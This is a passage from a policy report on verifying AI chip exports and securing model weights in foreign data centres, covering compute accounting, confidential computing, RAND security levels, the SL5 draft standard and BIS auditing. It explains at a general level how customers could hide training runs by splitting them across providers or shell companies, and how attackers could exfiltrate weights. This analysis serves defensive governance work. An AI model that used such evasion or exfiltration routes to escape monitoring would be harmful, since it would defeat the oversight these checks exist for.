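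The auditor can also start from the total number of chips and check what they were all doing. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting". In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. Suppose verified customers used 6.5 million, and the chips were idle or under repair for another 300,000. That leaves 400,000 unexplained chip-hours, equivalent to 556 chips running all month. At 40% utilisation, those chips could have performed about 5.7 × 10^23 operations. A secret training run of 10^24 operations could have been done in the unexplained chip-hours only if utilisation was at least 70%, which would be unusually high.

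Companies have also used cruder measures. In early November 2026, before BIS issued its rule, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. Nvidia's staff gave this instruction verbally and applied it only to new contracts, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed the report. To comply, a provider would have to know each customer's nationality. A large provider could still rent Chinese companies a lot of computing power under this limit. 49% of the H100s in the imaginary data centre would give them more than six times what BIS now allows without a licence.

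### Splitting the work between providers

A customer can make its total computing use look small by renting from several providers. If it rents 250 H100s from each of four companies for 30 days, each company records about 2.6 × 10^23 operations, although the customer has performed 1.0 × 10^24 in all. Each company also supplies only about 4 million TPP. Unless the providers share their records, none of them has reason to think the customer is running a larger computation.

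The customer could use the four sets of chips at once, but they would have to exchange a lot of data over slower connections than those within one building. It could also use the providers in turn. Developers regularly save a partly trained model in a file called a checkpoint, and the customer could move this file from one data centre to the next. Training would take longer, but no provider would see the whole run.

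Scher and Thiergart expect this problem to get worse with improvements in distributed training, in which separate groups of chips train one model together. They warn that several groups of around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres.

Someone with access to all the providers' records could add up the totals, but only after working out that the four accounts belong to the same customer. If the customer opened each account through a different shell company, working that out again depends on KYC checks, and accurate counts are of limited use unless those checks identify the real customer.

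### What evidence can the machines provide?

Providers already keep usage logs, which record when each customer used which chips. These logs are useful because a false one would have to match a lot of other evidence, including invoices, network traffic and electricity bills. An operator that controls all of these records could still falsify them together.

Electricity use is harder to hide if the power company also records it. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so 1,000 of them at full load need about 700 kilowatts, plus power for cooling and other equipment. A high meter reading would contradict an operator's claim that those chips were in storage. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. The government could then compare the two without seeing any customer's data.

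Attested software provides evidence of which program a computer has loaded. As the program loads, the computer measures it and signs the result with a secret key, and a verifier compares the measurement with that of an approved program. This works well if the program can do only one thing, such as run a particular model. It reveals less about how the chips are being used if the program is a general tool for AI development, because developers use the same tools to train shopping assistants and military systems.

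The other methods are mostly research proposals. One is workload classification, which uses measurements to work out what kind of job a chip is doing. It usually aims to distinguish training from inference, the running of a finished model. Training often keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, with regular pauses while they exchange results, whereas the load from a public chatbot tends to rise and fall with its users' daily routines. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that classifying jobs from power use alone would probably be difficult if a government was trying to deceive the inspectors. The government could disguise training by adding pointless calculations or changing the timing. They thought temporary access to the customer's code would help, because inspectors could then see what known jobs looked like on that equipment.

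Even a good classifier would raise many false alarms. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs a month, of which ten are large training runs. If the classifier detects 95% of those runs and wrongly flags 5% of the other jobs, it will flag about 59 jobs, and only nine or ten of them will be large training runs. Inspectors could use the results to decide which customers to question, but not as grounds for punishing them.

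Scher and Thiergart also describe these proposals:

- **Re-running part of a job.** The operator declares what a customer did, and a verifier repeats a portion of it to see whether the results agree. Both sides would need to trust the data centre where this happened, because the verifier would be handling the customer's secrets.
- **Limiting the connections between chips.** Engineers might let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. Text from a chatbot takes up little space, but training a model with 70 billion parameters across several such groups could mean exchanging about 140 gigabytes at each step, unless the developer found a way to compress the data.
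- **Adding a secure processor to each chip.** The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job. A tamper-proof enclosure would destroy the chip if someone tried to interfere. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Limiting the connections as an export control would make training harder for every customer, including those the supplier's government wants to help. Operators can apply the 12 million TPP limit without classifying jobs. Classification would matter more for rules that allow some uses and forbid others, such as the exception for recommender systems.

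### Customers' secrets

Customers can reasonably object to some of these checks. A hospital has to protect its patients' records, and an AI developer may regard its training data and methods as its most valuable property. Even a list of chip-hours can be sensitive, because a competitor might infer from a sudden increase that the developer has started training a new model. The November rule adds to this concern because it requires suppliers to obtain information about a data centre's customers, and a supplier may also do business with those customers' rivals.

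Confidential computing can protect some of this information. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents the computer's owner can't read. Nvidia offers it on its recent data centre GPUs. In a typical arrangement:

1. The computer starts the protected environment and loads the customer's program.
2. The hardware signs a measurement of the program and the environment.
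3. The customer checks the signature and the measurement.
4. If they are correct, the customer sends a key that decrypts its data inside the environment.

The customer can then use a foreign data centre without having to trust the staff with its data. But this protection would also hide a forbidden project. The operator could still count the chips and hours and measure the electricity, but it could not inspect the program's data to see what the customer was doing.

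A verifier and a customer could get around this by agreeing on a program that runs inside the environment and reports only certain facts. The program might confirm that the customer had used an approved model and performed fewer than 10^24 operations, without revealing the model or the data. Scher and Thiergart discuss a similar arrangement for evaluating another country's AI models, in which the hardware would run only code that both sides had approved. They caution that existing chips may not be secure against a well-resourced government. Both sides would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which could be difficult for a government that already suspects that Nvidia's chips contain backdoors.

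### Quantity and purpose

An agreed program still can't show what a customer intends to do with the results. A chemist might use the same model, with almost the same questions, to design a medicine or a poison. A verifier could require the program to search for suspicious questions, but the program would make mistakes, and a careful user could split a dangerous project into parts that look harmless. The Emirati company G42 is developing its own system for tracking workloads, but that system will have the same difficulty recognising purpose.

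Small jobs are particularly hard to police. Suppose a group downloads a model whose weights are public and trains it further for weapons research on eight H100s for a week. At 40% utilisation, this takes about 1.9 × 10^21 operations, roughly a five-hundredth of the total in the earlier example. Eight H100s fit in one server, so a provider that examined only its largest customers would never look at the job. If the provider lowered its threshold enough to include the job, it would also have to examine many university projects and small businesses.

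People who know about a project may provide better evidence of its purpose than any measurement of the chips. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes could help verify a wide range of claims about AI development. An engineer may know that a supposedly medical model is for a weapons laboratory, even when the contracts, usage logs and power readings all look normal.

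## What would a security standard for storing and running AI models require?

A data centre can pass every check on its chips and customers and still have the model it hosts stolen. Someone who steals the weights can use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and nobody can recall the copy. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, found that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly, citing models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

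Operators can encrypt a model's weights on disk and in transit, so a thief who takes the file also needs the key. Protecting the weights is harder while the model is running. AI chips can't practically calculate with encrypted numbers, so the computer has to decrypt the weights in memory when it loads the model and keep them there for as long as the service runs. An administrator who controls the machine, or an intruder with the same powers, may be able to read them during that time.

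Thieves can also target a model from outside, by sending it a huge number of questions and training an imitation on the answers (distillation), or by trying to calculate some of its weights from its outputs (extraction). Encryption doesn't prevent either, so the operator also has to limit and monitor the questions.

### What changes when the model is abroad

Hosting a model in another country adds risks from local staff, laws and suppliers. RAND asked experts how likely different attackers were to make progress towards getting a model's weights from an average technology company with basic security. They roughly estimated that the best criminal groups had a 60–80% chance of doing so through bribery or other help from staff, and that the most determined states had a chance of more than 80%. They also estimated that a leading intelligence agency had a 40–60% chance of getting its own candidate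 hired. An American developer with a model in Johor relies on guards and technicians hired by another company, and may be unable to check their backgrounds as thoroughly as it would at home.

The experts mostly had in mind a foreign government stealing weights in secret. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have used state power to carry out operations on their own soil. In a partner's data centre, the host country's intelligence service could order a guard to open the door. The host's police might also seize servers in an unrelated investigation, without meaning to steal the model.

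Attackers could also get in through suppliers. A data centre needs contractors for its power, cooling and network, and any of them might carry a device into the building or have a remote connection to its equipment.

The host takes on risks too. It may have to accept locked rooms that a foreign company controls, and it could lose access to later models if a theft happens on its territory.

### Five levels of attacker

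RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways someone might steal weights, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to armed break-ins and military takeover. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them somewhere. RAND then defined five classes of attacker and a matching security level (SL) for each. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the original definitions and gives figures for the size of operation in each class.

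| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the operation | Example of an added safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Logs of who opens the weights |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, with strong encryption |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
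| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Complete isolation from outside networks, or sealed devices that never release the weights |

Insiders have far less money than a criminal syndicate, but they are in the middle class of attackers because they start with access. Each security level includes all the safeguards of the levels below it. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state may know of several software flaws that the defender doesn't.

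Even meeting SL5 would give little certainty of stopping an attack. RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely" stop the attacker, but SL5 only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against everyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable states.

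A data centre also can't make up for weak security in one area by spending more on another. Even if its network security is excellent, a thief can take a forgotten copy of the weights from a poorly guarded server.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

Model weights are large, so limiting how much data can leave a system makes them harder to steal. A model with 500 billion 16-bit weights takes up 1 terabyte, which a thief with an unrestricted 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in about 13 minutes. RAND's SL4 benchmark would use hardware, such as cables with limited capacity, to keep the total data leaving the protected system each year to a small share of the weights' size. It suggests 5%, or 50 gigabytes for this model.

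The thief may not need the whole file. Models can work fairly well with only 4 bits per weight, which would reduce this one to 250 gigabytes:

250 gigabytes ÷ 50 gigabytes per year = 5 years

By then the model would probably be out of date. To be safe, RAND advises defenders to assume that the useful information is at least ten times smaller than the file. On that assumption, the theft would take two years.

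The same limit applies to the model's legitimate answers. Fifty gigabytes a year is about 137 megabytes a day, or roughly 68,000 answers of 2 kilobytes (about 350 words) each. That is enough for each of a ministry's 10,000 employees to get nearly seven answers a day, but not for a public chatbot with millions of users. The operator could run more copies, each in its own protected system with its own limit, but a thief who got into several could take a different part of the weights from each.

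This may be why the experts argued so much about output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. Their effect depends largely on how many people the model has to serve.

### The SL5 Standard

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to make it achievable. About 100 people contribute to its technical work, including security engineers from leading AI laboratories. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft of a standard, version 0.1, dated March 2026. The group wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years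 to arrange, such as buildings, chips and trained staff.

The standard protects model weights, research that would help an adversary build a similar model, and the data that goes into and comes out of the most sensitive models. It is designed mainly for a laboratory that has almost fully automated its own AI research.

The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An overlay keeps the catalogue's text and adds instructions for a particular purpose. For instance, the catalogue requires entrance vestibules with interlocking doors at locations the organisation chooses, and the overlay specifies every entrance and exit of the secure area. An organisation that already follows the catalogue can see what it would have to add.

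Thiergart and colleagues add instructions in ten of the catalogue's control families:

- access control
- configuration management
- identification and authentication
- physical and environmental protection
- programme management
- personnel security
- acquisition of systems and services
- supply chain risk
- protection of systems and communications
- integrity of systems and information

The overlay is only partial. The authors plan to build the full version on Impact Level 6, an existing US Defense Department security baseline.

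**Facilities.** The computers must be in rooms that follow the applicable parts of ICD 705, the US intelligence directive on facilities for highly classified information. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier, and windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them. Nobody may bring in a wireless device. Equipment that processes the most sensitive models must sit in shielded racks, because a spy could otherwise learn something from its radio emissions. The racks must weaken these signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power.

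The weights stay in a "Weight Enclave", a smaller isolated network inside the secure one. Each enclave must be in a single building, and enclaves can't connect to one another over a network. Anyone moving more data than the enclave's output limit allows must carry it on encrypted disks. The paper acknowledges that these restrictions could make it impractical to train one model across several distant sites.

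An ally could, in principle, have its own enclave. But the secure network has no connection to the internet, so people could use the model only from other sites that met the same standard. That might suit a defence ministry or a national research laboratory, but it wouldn't suit a hospital network or a public service.

**Hardware.** The chip has to protect the model's weights even from the computer it is plugged into. It must block that computer's access to its memory, encrypt data it sends to other chips, run only code with an approved digital signature and resist physical tampering. These features are especially valuable abroad because the developer would not have to trust whoever administers the machines.

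Current chips don't meet all of these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues point out that some of the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the computer's main processor. Commercial chipmakers also don't promise to stop physical attacks, which is a serious gap when another company has the hardware in its building. Designers have to include the missing features before a chip goes into production, so customers need to ask for them years in advance. A small partner country acting alone would have little influence over Nvidia's designs.

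Every staff job gets one of five sensitivity levels. All employees fill in a detailed background form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the top two levels also require interviews with the employee and with referees. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure area without an escort, and at least two of them must be present. The organisation rechecks them every 13 months, and staff at the lowest level every 18 months.

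### What may need a government's help

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are good enough against the most capable states. A company can't search intelligence files to find out whether an applicant has met a foreign agent. They suggest that governments may have to share information, give laboratories classified contracts or pass new laws.

Governments can also offer better equipment. Only government bodies and their contractors can get the strongest encryption devices certified by the US National Security Agency or use a programme for buying chips from trusted factories. Under the draft, a company's own security chief approves its secure rooms. The draft leaves open how much assurance that gives compared with government approval.

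It is also unclear which government should help vet staff in an allied country. That country's security service can vet a local engineer better than an American company can, but the company would then have to trust that service. The draft lists vetting non-US citizens and staff at international offices as an unsolved problem.

### Protecting ideas as well as files

Someone who can't copy a model's weights may still learn how the developer made them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the 2024 framework to cover "algorithmic insights", the methods and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, improved methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. That is nearly a threefold gain each year, so stealing the methods can greatly reduce the number of chips a thief needs.

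Stolen weights give the thief one working model, while stolen methods can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips and engineers to use them.

Methods are also harder to guard, because an output limit can't stop an engineer from explaining an idea in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes for stealing insights. Six are new, including looking over someone's shoulder and drawing out a secret in conversation. Their main remedy is to divide the work so that few people know all of it. At the fourth of their five levels, staff face strict rules on foreign travel and must report certain relationships. At the fifth, they can't work remotely and may have to live on site.

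A partner that only hosts a finished model doesn't need to know how it was trained, so the developer can withhold its training methods with little loss to the partner. But the partner's data centre may need software that contains valuable know-how about running the model quickly and cheaply. The weights can also reveal some of the developer's methods. An organisation can choose different security levels for weights and methods, such as SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its methods.

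### Rules and baseline standards compared

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the government dropped before it had any practical effect, would have legally required some security for model weights. Its limits on where data centres could store controlled weights protected mainly against host governments and local insiders, since remote hackers can attack a server in any country. Even a highly secure data centre in Malaysia couldn't have stored the weights, whereas a developer using the security levels would first assess which attackers it could withstand.

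Europe has taken a broader and milder approach. The European standards body ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), known as EN 304 223, sets out 13 principles covering an AI system from design to disposal. ETSI's members adopted it in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. It applies to ordinary business software as well as the most powerful models, but not to systems that academics build only for research.

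The standard's only provision specifically about confidential weights tells developers to put "proportionate protections" in place, but it doesn't define "proportionate". A developer might reasonably decide that this means a password and encryption for a small translation model, but it could also mean guards and an isolated network for a model that a foreign intelligence service wants to steal. ETSI names types of attack, such as slipping malicious examples into training data, but doesn't specify how capable an attacker the system should withstand.

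ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), or TS 104 033, is closer to the needs of a data centre. It is for designers of the computers that train and run AI models. Its subjects include encrypting data in storage and transit, protecting models while a chip is processing them, separating users who share a chip, and keeping secure logs. It links its requirements to those of the baseline standard.

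| Document | Whom it binds | Attacker it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's security levels | Nobody, unless a company or contract adopts them | Five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states |
| Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft | Nobody yet; written for leading laboratories | The most capable states |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Would have bound exporters of controlled weights and data centres that sought approval | Mainly host governments and insiders outside the closest partner countries |
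| ETSI's EN 304 223 | Developers, operators and data managers that adopt it or promise to follow it | Types of attack, with no measure of the attacker's strength |
| ETSI's TS 104 033 | Platform designers that adopt it or promise to follow it | Organised by the platform's functions, not by attacker |

A partner government could use the European standards as the minimum for all AI systems and add a security level in contracts for advanced models. A buyer who asks only for compliance with EN 304 223 would not know whether the data centre could stop a criminal gang, let alone a state.

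### One model in a partner's data centre

Suppose an American developer agrees to keep a copy of the 1-terabyte model in the imaginary data centre with 10,000 chips. The two companies aim for roughly SL4.

The developer has to authorise each copy of a model before it leaves the United States. RAND would require approval from several people, including a senior executive, and would allow no more than 20 people to make copies. The evidence of authorisation is a signed record of who approved the copy, where it is going and how many copies the data centre may keep.

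The developer then encrypts the file and sends it, either over an encrypted connection or on a disk with a courier. It also calculates a cryptographic hash, a short string that will be different if anyone alters the file. ETSI requires developers to publish hashes for model components they provide to others. If the data centre calculates the same hash from the file it receives, the file is intact. But a matching hash doesn't prove that nobody copied the file on the way, so the developer keeps the decryption key for now.

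The operator stores the encrypted file on dedicated machines in a guarded room. It keeps records of who enters the room and logs of which accounts open the file, and it searches its network for unauthorised copies. While the file is encrypted, a technician who stole the disk could not read it.

Loading the model is more dangerous than storing it, because the chips need the key to decrypt it. With confidential computing, the developer sends the key into each chip's protected environment only after checking the chip's signed attestation, so the local staff never see it. A log records the attestation and when the key was released. These records are good evidence that a dishonest administrator did not get the key, but weaker evidence that a laboratory able to open the chip and read its memory did not.

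While the model is running, RAND would allow only approved code to run in the protected environment, and that code could send out answers but not weights. Hardware limits the outgoing data, and the logs travel over a one-way connection to a system where nobody can edit them. An auditor can compare the logs with the metered outgoing data. If the service gave 40,000 answers of 2 kilobytes in a day, about 80 megabytes should have left. If the meter shows 130 megabytes, the operator has to explain the other 50. The security team also tries to smuggle data out, to find weaknesses before a thief does.

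ETSI requires the parties to securely delete the relevant data and configuration details when the contract ends. The simplest method is to destroy every copy of the encryption key, which leaves the stored file unreadable. This works only if nobody has a spare, and at SL5 RAND forbids any backup way to recover a lost key. The operator can then wipe or shred the disks while the developer's representative watches. The record of the key's destruction and the disks' serial numbers serve as evidence.

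Deletion is the hardest step to verify, because shredding the known copies doesn't prove that there were no others. The earlier records help rule out other copies. If the meter shows that only 60 gigabytes left the protected system in two years, nobody can have sent even the 250-gigabyte version out through the metered connections. Someone could still have carried it out on a disk, so the developer also needs the records of searches at the door.

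### Where security stands in 2026

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already take many of the measures at the lower levels, and that they could start work on the third level now. The two highest levels would change how a company operates and might require government help. The 2028/2029 target for SL5 also implies that the leading laboratories have not yet reached it. Security chiefs or their deputies at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to Thiergart and colleagues' draft, but contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

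Neither group grades individual developers, so an allied government that wants to know whether a developer has reached SL2 or SL3 would have to ask the developer or pay for an assessment. Developers may publish less about their security as it improves, because at SL4 a developer should keep important details of its defences secret.

None of these documents describes a working arrangement for hosting restricted models for allied governments, but RAND considered cases in which a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises. At SL5, it expects such organisations to use sealed devices that hold the weights and answer queries but can't release the weights to anyone. RAND knew of no such device for AI models in 2024.

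RAND's SL4 benchmark also bars third parties from accessing the weights or the protected system around them. On a strict reading, a partner could own the building and supply the electricity but couldn't enter the room housing the system. A government that wants a model on its own soil so that it can control the service may find this hard to accept, because if the developer's staff control access, they can also switch the model off.

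### Can partners afford the highest levels?

Top-level security may cost more than a partner can pay and take longer than it will wait. For SL4, RAND recommends a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of whom have direct experience with attacks by capable states. A cloud company in a small country might not be able to hire ten such people. SL5 also needs special buildings and chips that don't exist yet. In the meantime, the partner could buy a less capable model from another country that sets few security conditions, or download one whose weights are public.

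Partners don't need the same security for every model. RAND expects requirements to depend on how dangerous each model is, and sees no value in guarding copies of a model whose weights are already public. Thiergart and colleagues likewise reserve their strictest controls for models above a capability threshold. A health ministry that wants to summarise patient records could run a modest model at SL2 and spend most of its effort protecting patients' data. SL5 would be necessary only for a model whose theft could seriously harm national security.

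This answers most of the objection for ordinary uses. It doesn't help a partner that wants the most capable model available, since that model is the most likely to need SL4 or SL5. Such a partner could use the model over the internet while the weights stay in the United States. It would avoid the cost of guarding the weights but would depend on a foreign company and government for access. A model that needs complete isolation couldn't be offered over the internet.

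Varying the requirements by model also depends on someone rating each model's risk correctly. RAND describes the assessment of large-scale risks from AI as a young field. In the SL5 draft, the laboratory sets its own threshold, but it may prefer a low rating because a high one would make the model more expensive to deploy and harder to sell. A partner may also prefer a low rating, because the partner would get the model sooner. An independent assessor could correct for this, but only if the laboratory gave it enough access to test the model.

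The rating can also change, for example if a developer discovers after a year that a model is better at designing weapons than its first tests suggested. If the partner's building has no separate rooms or space for guards and shielding, upgrading it to a higher level could take years. RAND advises organisations that expect to need a higher level soon to begin the slowest work while they are still completing the lower levels. A partner planning a new data centre would therefore need to decide before construction starts which models it may want to host.

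## Who should do the checking?

Four parties could check a foreign data centre: the supplier's government, the company that exported the chips, the host government or an accredited private auditor. Each can see different evidence and has some reason not to disclose problems it finds.

| Checker | Access | Skill | Independence | Incentive to report bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's government | Export records and intelligence, but it needs permission to visit | Trained investigators, too few engineers | No profit from the sale, though ministers also promote exports | Can win penalties, but may embarrass whoever approved the licence |
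| Exporter | Serial numbers, chip keys and rights under the sales contract | Knows the hardware best | Weak, because it earns more by selling more | Avoids prosecution, but may lose a customer |
| Host government | Police powers, customs files and electricity records | Varies by country | May want the data centre's investment and jobs | Shows Washington that it cooperates, but may bring stricter terms for the whole country |
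| Accredited auditor | Whatever the licence or contract allows | Can hire specialists | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Protects its accreditation, but may lose a client |

### How much BIS can check

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. Officers posted at US embassies and consulates made about 88% of the checks. BIS had only 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), so each would have made about 135 checks that year, or roughly one every two working days. The checks covered all kinds of controlled goods, of which AI chips are a small part.

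Jeffrey Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to Congress as head of BIS, said that enforcement staff have more cases and leads than they can handle. He thinks the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* gives the agency's total budget, and Kessler gives the figures for enforcement:

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
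|---|---|---|
| Total BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

BIS may not get all of this. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million, and Avellar and Grunewald think that even $450 million would leave BIS short. Even with more money, BIS would need time to develop experienced inspectors. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had not made a bureau-wide one since 2016.

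BIS has no central register of exported chips, so nobody can say exactly what share of them its officers check. Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald of IAPS recommend about 70 visits a month, or 840 a year, for every million AI chips. A million chips would fill 100 data centres the size of the imaginary one. At that rate, the 1,840 checks BIS officers made in 2025 would have been enough for about 2.2 million chips, if they had inspected nothing but AI chips. Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year, although many stay in the United States. Megaspeed's 136,000 chips alone would need about 114 visits a year.

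More officers won't help much if nobody follows up on their work. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 post-shipment checks that BIS had approved for China and Hong Kong over five years and found 99 still open, including 23 that no officer had carried out. BIS managers learned of the open checks from the auditors, because BIS's software couldn't send reminders and someone had to look up each check by hand.

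In 2024 BIS made 174 of these checks against almost 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong, about one in 10,000. BIS fairly objects to comparisons like this because most American exports fall outside its authority, and many of the rest, such as farm goods, pose little risk. But when the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General audited checks related to Russia, it asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it ought to check. BIS refused, arguing that a target would push officers to rush. The auditors replied that BIS already sets yearly targets for its checks. A target for the chance of detecting a diversion would reduce the pressure to rush, since a hurried visit that misses a replica would add little to that chance.

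### What exporters and host governments can add

Nvidia can run checks that BIS can't, such as matching a serial number to a chip's secret key. Exporters also have far more staff in contact with customers. But a seller may prefer not to investigate thoroughly. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers aren't liable for what happens after a distributor resells their chips unless they had "knowledge" that the distributor intended to divert them. An exporter that investigates may gain that knowledge and have to give up the sale. The ban on "self-blinding" is meant to prevent deliberate ignorance, but it is hard to prove that a company chose not to ask.

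Exporters also rely on end-use certificates and letters of assurance, but NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that these are only the buyer's own statements. BIS does little to test whether companies' checks work. The inspector general found in an audit of unauthorised releases of technology to China that BIS had no programme for assessing companies' internal controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*.

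A host government can search a warehouse, question its manager under oath and demand customs and electricity records, but it may not be willing to. Under the November rule, BIS considers a government's cooperation when it licenses exports to Malaysia and four other countries. A Malaysian minister who uncovers a smuggling ring shows that the country enforces the rules, but also reveals that it has a smuggling problem. BIS could encourage honesty by promising not to tighten a country's terms over violations that its own government finds and reports.

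*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends posting American attachés in countries that smugglers use as transit points and running joint investigations with local customs authorities. BIS would get access to local records and share some of its intelligence with local officials. But attachés who depend on a host's goodwill may find it harder to criticise the host.

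### The export auditor proposal

In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (March 2026), Aarne and Grunewald proposed that private auditors make most of the routine visits. Importers of certain goods would have to hire an auditor accredited by BIS, which would also approve the auditor's plan. For AI chips, the auditor would mainly confirm who has them and that they haven't been moved to a prohibited location. It would visit data centres at random, compare the number of servers with the records and examine a few servers closely. Auditors could also develop cheaper methods. They would report any evidence of a violation to BIS.

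BIS could require audits as a licence condition, or it could exempt audited shipments from licensing. The second option would give honest buyers faster deliveries in return for inspections, much as the 2024 programme for data centres did.

Accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, manufacturers and start-ups could all apply for accreditation. Accrediting manufacturers seems unwise unless BIS stops them from auditing their own customers. Otherwise Nvidia could earn money from a sale and then be the only outsider to check where the chips went.

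Aarne and Grunewald estimate that 70 visits a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visit larger sites more often. On a simple model, this means that auditors need about a 39% chance each month of visiting the site where that chip should be:

1 − (1 − 0.39)^6 ≈ 0.95

The 70 visits would then have to cover about 390,000 chips a month, or 5,600 per visit. That is plausible if most chips are in large data centres. But an auditor who looked closely at a few servers would rarely find one missing chip among 5,600. The estimate is more convincing for a diversion large enough to show up in a count of servers, but only if the auditor recognises replicas.

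They estimate that the audits would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, and call this an upper limit because competition should reduce it. That is only $3,000 a visit, and a careful inspection of thousands of chips, with travel and testing equipment, could easily cost more. But even at ten times the estimate, the audits would cost $25 per chip each year, and Aarne and Grunewald's figures imply that a chip sells for around $50,000. Cost is therefore not a strong reason to reject the proposal.

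BIS would need three people for two to five months to set up the programme and a team of six to 14 to run it, although Aarne and Grunewald say these figures are highly uncertain. BIS also has relevant experience from vetting validated end users and reading their reports.

The hardest liability question is how to treat an auditor that misses a diversion. BIS could penalise an auditor that failed to carry out its approved plan, but one that followed the plan and still counted 1,000 convincing replicas as real servers would have a good defence. Making auditors liable for every missed diversion might lead reputable firms to refuse work in the riskiest countries. As a middle course, BIS could penalise auditors for missing anything a competent inspector should have noticed, and write the tests for replicas into every plan. The importer would remain liable for the diversion itself.

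Auditors would also create a valuable collection of secrets. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that companies upload inventories and maps of their server racks to a BIS platform. The trade news site MeriTalk reports that when the inspector general's team simulated an intruder inside BIS's systems, the agency did not effectively detect or respond to the attack. Until BIS fixes this, a data centre has good reason to show an inspector its floor plan on site rather than send the agency a copy.

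### When the audited company pays

An importer that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Prosecutors say a manager in the alleged Super Micro scheme arranged for a "friendly" auditor. The problem is older than AI chips. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so Andersen had a lot to lose by challenging its client. Enron collapsed the next year after years of false accounts. In 2012 a fire killed more than 250 people at a garment factory in Karachi a few weeks after private inspectors certified its working conditions.

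An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers better evidence about remedies. Factories there had to pay private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, Esther Duflo and other economists assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Because the economists made the changes together, the result doesn't show which change mattered most.

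BIS could copy most of this. Importers would pay into a fund, and BIS would choose the auditor for each visit. Its own officers would repeat a small share of the inspections without telling the auditor which ones. Repeating 5% would mean 42 visits a year per million chips, which 65 officials abroad could probably manage. BIS could also forbid auditors to sell other services to the companies they inspect.

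Assigning auditors to importers would weaken the competition that Aarne and Grunewald hope will produce better methods, because importers couldn't choose a firm for being cheaper or less disruptive. But importers who can choose might also favor firms that find nothing. BIS could preserve some useful competition by giving more work to firms that catch planted replicas or charge less for equally accurate inspections.

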